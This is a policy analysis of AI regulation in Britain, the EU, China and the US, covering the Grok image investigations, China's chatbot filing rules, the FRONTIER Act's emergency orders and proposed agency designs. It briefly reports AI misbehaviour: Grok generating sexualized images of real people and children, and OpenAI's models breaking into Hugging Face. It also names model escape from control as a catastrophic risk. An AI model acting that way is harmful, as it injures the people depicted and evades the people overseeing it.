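In 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. It did not put the principles into law or give regulators new powers to enforce them, so each regulator can apply them only as far as its own statutes allow.

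In Britain, the four regulators most concerned with digital services meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Three of them set it up in 2020: Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law; and the Competition and Markets Authority. The fourth, the Financial Conduct Authority, joined in 2021.

The forum's most practical product was an advice service that it piloted for a year from April 2024. A company with a question for at least two of the regulators could submit it once and get a joint informal answer. For example, a lender planning a chatbot might ask how to explain a loan to customers without collecting more personal data than it needs. The Financial Conduct Authority and the ICO would otherwise have answered separately, and each might have missed the other's concern.

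The forum has also published joint research on algorithms and AI. According to a TechRound article for startups, a recent paper suggests that British and EU rules are converging on transparency, accountability and risk controls, though their structures differ.

But the forum has no legal powers of its own. It cannot fine a company, decide which regulator has jurisdiction or make one member defer to another, and its advice service did not bind the regulators. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended establishing the forum in law, but the government did not do so. The medicines regulator and the Bank of England are not among its four members, so the hardest questions about a chatbot that suggests drug doses, for example, could fall outside the forum.

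A separate British body, the AI Security Institute in the science and technology department, has tested frontier models since the government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is not a regulator, so if it found that a model could help someone break into a power company's network, it could warn the developer and ministers but could not delay the release. The US Commerce Department's testing center has the same limitation.

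The ICO comes closest to regulating the models themselves, because developers usually train them on some personal data. In October 2026 it said that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Linkomies, *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*). But data law is poorly suited to some risks, since a model can be very good at finding software flaws without misusing anyone's personal data.

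### The Grok investigations

The same episode tested both the European and British arrangements in the winter of 2025–2026. Users of the social network X could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress that person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualized images of children.

At least five authorities in the EU and Britain took up the matter:

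| Authority | Law | Opened in 2026 | Whom it investigates | Known progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | January 12 | X | Narrowed in October; no findings |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | January 26 | X | Undecided in early December |
| ICO | UK data-protection law | February 3 | X and xAI | No known decision |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | February 17 | X | No known decision |
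| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | January, as part of an older case | X | Searched X's Paris offices |

The authorities in these overlapping cases are examining different duties. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ireland's media regulator is helping, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining the use of Europeans' personal data in the images. A photo of a real woman is her personal data, so the case concerns her rights even if nobody posts the altered version.

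The clearest duplication is between the ICO and the Irish commission. They apply similar laws to the same X company because Britain kept much of the GDPR when it left the EU but no longer shares the EU's system of lead authorities. The ICO (2026) says it is working with international regulators and coordinating with Ofcom through the forum. It is the only authority in the table investigating xAI, the developer. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls the ICO's route "arguably the more straightforward" because the legal questions are not new.

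Ofcom found a gap in the Online Safety Act, which it enforces. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. The Act clearly covers X when a user posts an image that Grok made. But xAI also offers Grok as a separate app, and the Act's duties on illegal content don't apply if the app makes an image without searching the internet and shows it only to the person who asked.

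If xAI's app makes a pornographic image, the company may have to check that the user is an adult, but the Online Safety Act doesn't require it to stop the app from making the image. The person who requests it could still be breaking the law, because creating or requesting an intimate image without consent became a crime in Britain three days after Ofcom's statement.

Ofcom was still considering a case about xAI's age checks, so Digital Policy Alert slightly overstates things when it describes Ofcom as having found xAI outside its jurisdiction. The government planned to close the loophole for chatbots, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

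The ICO can cover part of what Ofcom can't, because data law applies to making an image as well as spreading it. But data law protects only identifiable people. If the child in a Grok image were not real, the image would still be illegal in Britain, but the ICO would have a much weaker claim unless the case concerned the photos used in training.

The EU also had no single law that specifically prohibited "nudification", though several dealt with privacy, transparency and the spread of such images, according to Euronews (2026). The digital omnibus added a ban, which took effect on December 2. It covers systems sold for making such images or without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second category matters most for Grok, since xAI could say that it sells a general-purpose chatbot. Fines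 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes the ban as adding a rule on creation to the Digital Services Act's rules on distribution.

The AI Office would probably enforce the ban against Grok, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot. A national authority would enforce it against a small company that built a nudification app on somebody else's model. The ban doesn't apply to images that Grok made the previous winter, so any penalty for those has to come from the older laws.

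Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of the laws it had. Under the Digital Services Act, X had to identify and reduce serious risks on its platform. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, and in one it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If the Commission had challenged X's omission of Grok earlier, it might have prevented much of the harm on X. It would have been harder for the Commission to use the Act against an app that shows each image to only one person.

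Ofcom's case has led to one reported change so far. Ofcom found that some pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved their age, and X fixed this. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. X also says it took measures on Grok in January, long before any regulator had reached a decision. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot in response to the scandal.

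Division among regulators doesn't explain most of the delay in Europe. The Commission can decide its case without any other authority's consent, but it still hadn't done so after ten months. Vergnolle mentions intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. When one body has sole charge, a foreign government has only that body to press, while Irish data regulators and French prosecutors can continue their cases whatever the Commission does.

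### China: one leader and seven signatures

China's rules for public chatbots apply to the service provider, so they avoid the gap that Ofcom found between sharing an image and making one. China's rules on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, also require face-editing services to remind users to get the consent of the person shown.

The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on rules for generative AI. It published a draft under its own name in April 2023, then issued the final version that July with six other agencies: the economic planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

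The final version was milder than the draft. The draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final rules require only effective measures to improve it. They also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. The new signatories included agencies responsible for economic growth, which may have influenced the changes, as may the companies and scholars who had publicly criticized the draft.

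A company that wants to offer a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must have it assessed and file it with China's Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, a reviewer put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a model that is good at finding software flaws could still pass.

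The system also requires a company that builds on another developer's model to use one that has already completed the filing process. Some products that only call such a model need just a simpler local registration. The reviewer of a product can therefore rely on the model's earlier filing, while an American health or bank regulator might have to assess a product without an earlier filing to rely on.

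China's ministries still make rules for their own fields. In 2022, for example, health authorities banned online clinics from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. A chatbot filed with regulators would still be subject to that ban, whereas Utah's AI office could waive state rules to let a similar system prescribe.

The number of agencies involved leaves room for rivalry. The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who studied Chinese energy policy in the 1980s, described a government in which ministries of equal rank can't give each other orders. They have to bargain, and disputes they can't settle go to a higher level.

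In 2009, for example, China's publishing regulator told NetEase to stop signing up new players for the online game *World of Warcraft*. The culture ministry publicly replied that the regulator had overstepped its authority. The central office that assigns agencies their duties had issued a ruling on online games only two months earlier, but the two agencies interpreted it differently.

AI policy has had milder competition of this kind. In 2022 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, identified three approaches, each led by a different part of the bureaucracy. The Cyberspace Administration wrote binding rules for online algorithms, a research academy under the industry ministry developed tests and certificates, and the science ministry promoted ethics reviews. Although the Cyberspace Administration is formally equal to the ministries, it has an advantage in such contests because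 it is also the office of a Communist Party commission, led by Xi Jinping, that can overrule them.

A general AI law could fix these roles more firmly. The cabinet put a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. Lawmakers instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, whose first article on AI took effect on January 1, 2026. The article provides for support for research and computing power, better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but it doesn't name an agency to carry this out.

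## Which reforms have been proposed, and what would each one fix?

Some proposed reforms would make US agencies coordinate without changing their powers. Others would give one body responsibility for frontier models. The main AI safety bill before Congress in 2026 would put the Commerce Department in charge of catastrophic risks from these models, and leave uses such as lending and medicine to the agencies that already regulate them.

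### Making the existing agencies coordinate

Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies or abolishing some of their functions won't solve the problems of shared authority. Their 2012 report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*, discusses duties to consult, formal agreements and joint policymaking. The President can add central review of agencies' rules. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, most joint policymaking is voluntary, even though the average law gives power to almost three agencies.

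A duty to consult another agency is stronger if it includes a duty to respond to that agency's advice. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury must consult Commerce about tests of frontier models but can ignore the answer. By contrast, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a hydroelectric dam, it must adopt the conditions that fish and wildlife agencies recommend or publish findings that explain why not. Opponents can challenge those findings in court, which makes the duty enforceable. Congress could similarly require Commerce to consult the health department before suspending a model that hospitals use, and to publish its reasons if it overrides the department's objections.

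Agreements between agencies, usually called memorandums of understanding, are easier to write, but they are also easier to break because each agency keeps its statutory powers, a new agency head can withdraw, and courts seldom enforce the terms. The FDA's commissioner rejected the 2021 agreement on gene-edited animals even though a senior official in his department had signed it. Congress can require an agreement, as it did when it told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the FTC to coordinate their enforcement, but it can't easily make the agencies cooperate in good faith.

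Joint rules bind more firmly because each agency issues them under its own statute after public comment. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency issued matching standards for vehicle emissions and fuel economy, so carmakers could design one fleet to meet both. For AI, the bank regulators and the consumer bureau could jointly specify what information a lender must be able to get from the developer of a model it rents. But joint rules are slow to write. Five financial agencies took until December 2013 to finish a rule on banks' speculative trading that Congress had ordered in July 2010.

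White House review relies on the President's authority over agencies, so its strength depends on how much the President cares about the matter. The White House budget office can send back a draft rule that conflicts with another agency's. But its regular review doesn't cover lawsuits, contract disputes or a private letter to one company, and those were the main tools used in the 2026 disputes over Anthropic.

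Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate can make it unclear who in the executive branch is accountable and make the agencies more independent of the President. Shah would reduce these risks by involving the President before the agencies act. Coordination also gives no agency new power over developers, so it can't help where all of the agencies lack jurisdiction.

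### Four designs

The simplest design leaves AI to the agencies that already regulate each sector. In its 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. The FDA would keep judging medical software and bank supervisors would keep examining lenders, each with staff who know the field.

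Other proposals would keep the existing regulators and add a central technical body to test models for all of them. Commerce's testing center could become that body, but it has no statute of its own. The draft Great American AI Act would give it one by incorporating the text of an earlier bipartisan bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A credit union regulator without staff who can test language models could then ask the center to measure how reliably a model reads loan documents.

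A third group of proposals would create a new agency, usually with the power to license. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz describes a model bill that would create an agency called FAISA and sort AI systems into four tiers of concern.

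*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency with the narrower task of reviewing the security risks of frontier models. The agency would have emergency powers and milder remedies for less serious problems. Rasser also wants allied governments to eventually recognize one another's reviews.

Under supervised self-regulation, companies write and enforce common standards, and a government agency can overrule them. The United States already regulates stockbrokers this way. A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes rules for brokers and can expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of the rules and can review the penalties. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force,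 may permit leading AI developers to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security.

### What the 2026 bills would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that they dropped the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. In October Politico published a separate draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

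| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Draft that Anthropic circulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks developers | Private auditors with a license from Commerce's testing center | Private auditors; those that assess the largest developers need a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce | Private evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | No emergency power; federal and state attorneys general can seek injunctions for violations | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
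| Fines | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Amounts not settled |
| Which state laws it overrides | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar to FRONTIER; also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
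| Latest status | Developed into the FRONTIER Act | Before two House committees | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

The June draft would turn the testing center into something close to a regulator. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, income from fees, and permission to pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The center would also leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology and get the power to write rules, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. But its own testing program would be voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The center could punish a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if the auditor judged the developer's precautions inadequate. The center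 might not be able to punish a developer for ignoring the auditor's advice.

The FRONTIER Act partly fills that gap with emergency orders. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must contribute by helping to make certain weapons, committing acts such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If the risk is "present or impending", the process works as follows:

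1. An auditor that finds such a risk refers the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
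4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives licensed auditors a reason to be strict. An auditor loses its license if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. However, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer learns to train equally dangerous models below that threshold, the Commerce Department will need a new law to regulate them.

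The draft that Anthropic circulated would require Commerce to persuade a judge before a model could be stopped. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the court's first suspension would last 45 days, the same as a provisional order under FRONTIER. The main difference is who has to go to court. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could stop a model the same night a tester found a serious danger, and the developer would have to challenge the order. Under the draft Anthropic circulated, the model could stay in use until Commerce had made its case.

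Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Judges normally give some weight to an agency's findings of fact, so this would make Commerce's case harder than usual. Hashim also reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it in use. That complaint may be slightly overstated, since the court would already have to find an imminent risk of mass harm. The lack of standards for evaluators seems more serious, because developers would choose and pay their evaluators, who could win business by being lenient.

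There is still a reasonable argument for requiring a judge's approval, because a Commerce Secretary could use an emergency order against a company the administration dislikes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. The draft would therefore probably have blocked Commerce's June 12 letter, which took effect without a court order, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection.

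The leaked text never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as saying that the text left out some of what Anthropic wants. Stanciuc reports that the company will rewrite the part on state laws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

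The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on July 23, so Congress has divided responsibility for the bill too (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and hold the committee stage in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by early December.

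### How each design handles four problems

The table gives a rough assessment of whether each design would deal with four problems. The FRONTIER Act has its own row because it combines private auditors with a department that can stop a model.

| Design | Danger before any product exists | Use that falls between agencies | Conflicting orders to one company | Capture of, or pressure on, a single regulator |
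| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sectoral agencies alone | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Sectoral agencies plus a central tester | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Commerce with emergency powers (FRONTIER) | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| New licensing agency | Yes | Partly | Partly | No, without strong safeguards |
| Supervised self-regulation | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Sectoral agencies alone would leave the first three problems largely unchanged. A model still in testing has no medical or financial use for an agency to regulate. A general-purpose chatbot could keep giving insulin advice without FDA review, and the Pentagon could again exclude a model that other departments were using. The design resists pressure better, because a developer that wins over one agency still has to deal with the others. But when no agency has a suitable power, officials may stretch an unsuitable one,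 as Commerce did in June. R Street, a free-market think tank, warns that any administration could now use export controls against a developer that becomes "inconvenient".

A central tester could discover a model's dangerous ability before release, but couldn't make the developer delay the release. It could also tell the FDA that a general-purpose chatbot gives bad insulin advice, though the FDA might still lack power to act. Shared test results would reduce disputes about facts, but they wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was mainly about contract terms. There is less reason to seek control of a body that can't approve or ban models, but the White House's informal takeover of the testing center in 2026 shows how vulnerable such a body is. A statute and a separate budget would help protect it. The most serious objection is that if the FDA, the NSA and the bank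 regulators all rely on one set of tests, they will all miss whatever those tests miss.

The FRONTIER Act would address early dangers well because the Commerce Secretary's orders could cover development and a company's internal use, as long as the model is above the threshold and the risk is imminent. It wouldn't cover bad medical advice that harms patients one at a time. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which would remove one source of conflicting orders. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy the model, and export officials could still act on other grounds. Hearings, court review and reports to Congress would give some protection against political pressure, but the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who would license the auditors. Bullock's doubt about the earlier draft also applies here. Commerce may not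 treat the work as a priority, and Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety.

A new licensing agency could intervene earliest, if Congress required a license before training. It could also attach conditions to ordinary uses, such as a ban on dosing advice, but it would then need expertise in medicine, lending and every other field where people use a model. Unless Congress took powers away from existing agencies, companies would have one more regulator whose orders might conflict with the others'. The agency would also be an obvious target for lobbying, and large developers might welcome a license that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture, since another company's unverified claim reportedly led to the June shutdown. That is a good argument against the present system, but it doesn't show that a new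 agency would resist pressure better, which would depend partly on who could appoint and remove its head.

The one advantage of self-regulation is that developers know about a new model before anyone else. They could agree to test it before using it internally, or adopt a common standard for health advice without waiting for Congress to extend the FDA's jurisdiction. However, government agencies would not have to follow these standards, so they would continue to issue conflicting orders. The industry would also write its own rules, so protection against capture would depend almost entirely on the supervisor. The comparison with stockbrokers is weak on this point because Congress gave the SEC power over brokers and their self-regulatory body, while the Director of National Intelligence has no similar power over AI developers. A developer could also leave the AI industry's body when a rule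 became expensive. Competitors that agree on when to release products may need protection from antitrust law.

### What merging agencies costs

Congress could try to avoid turf disputes by moving all AI regulation into one department. It did something similar after the September 11 attacks, when a 2002 law combined all or part of 22 agencies, with roughly 170,000 employees, into the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration, customs and agricultural inspectors at the border, who had worked for three departments, joined a single agency.

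The rest of the merger was slow and expensive. The Government Accountability Office put the department's transformation on its list of high-risk programs in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later. The department didn't get a fully clean financial audit until 2013. Congress had merged the agencies but not its own oversight of them, so in 2004 the department's leaders answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees, according to the commission on the September 11 attacks.

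The merger may also have weakened some of the agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had reported directly to the President, but it became one part of a department focused on terrorism and lost some of its work on disaster preparedness. After the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave that work back and limited the department's power to take it away again. Poor leadership and the storm's size also contributed to the failure.

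Nor did one department produce one set of rules, since three Homeland Security agencies still have conflicting requirements for reporting cyberattacks.

Moving every agency's AI work into one department would be much harder to justify than combining the government's few frontier-model testers, a far smaller job that might be worth the disruption. The larger move would, for example, separate the FDA's software reviewers from its drug experts, and judging a chatbot that suggests doses takes both.
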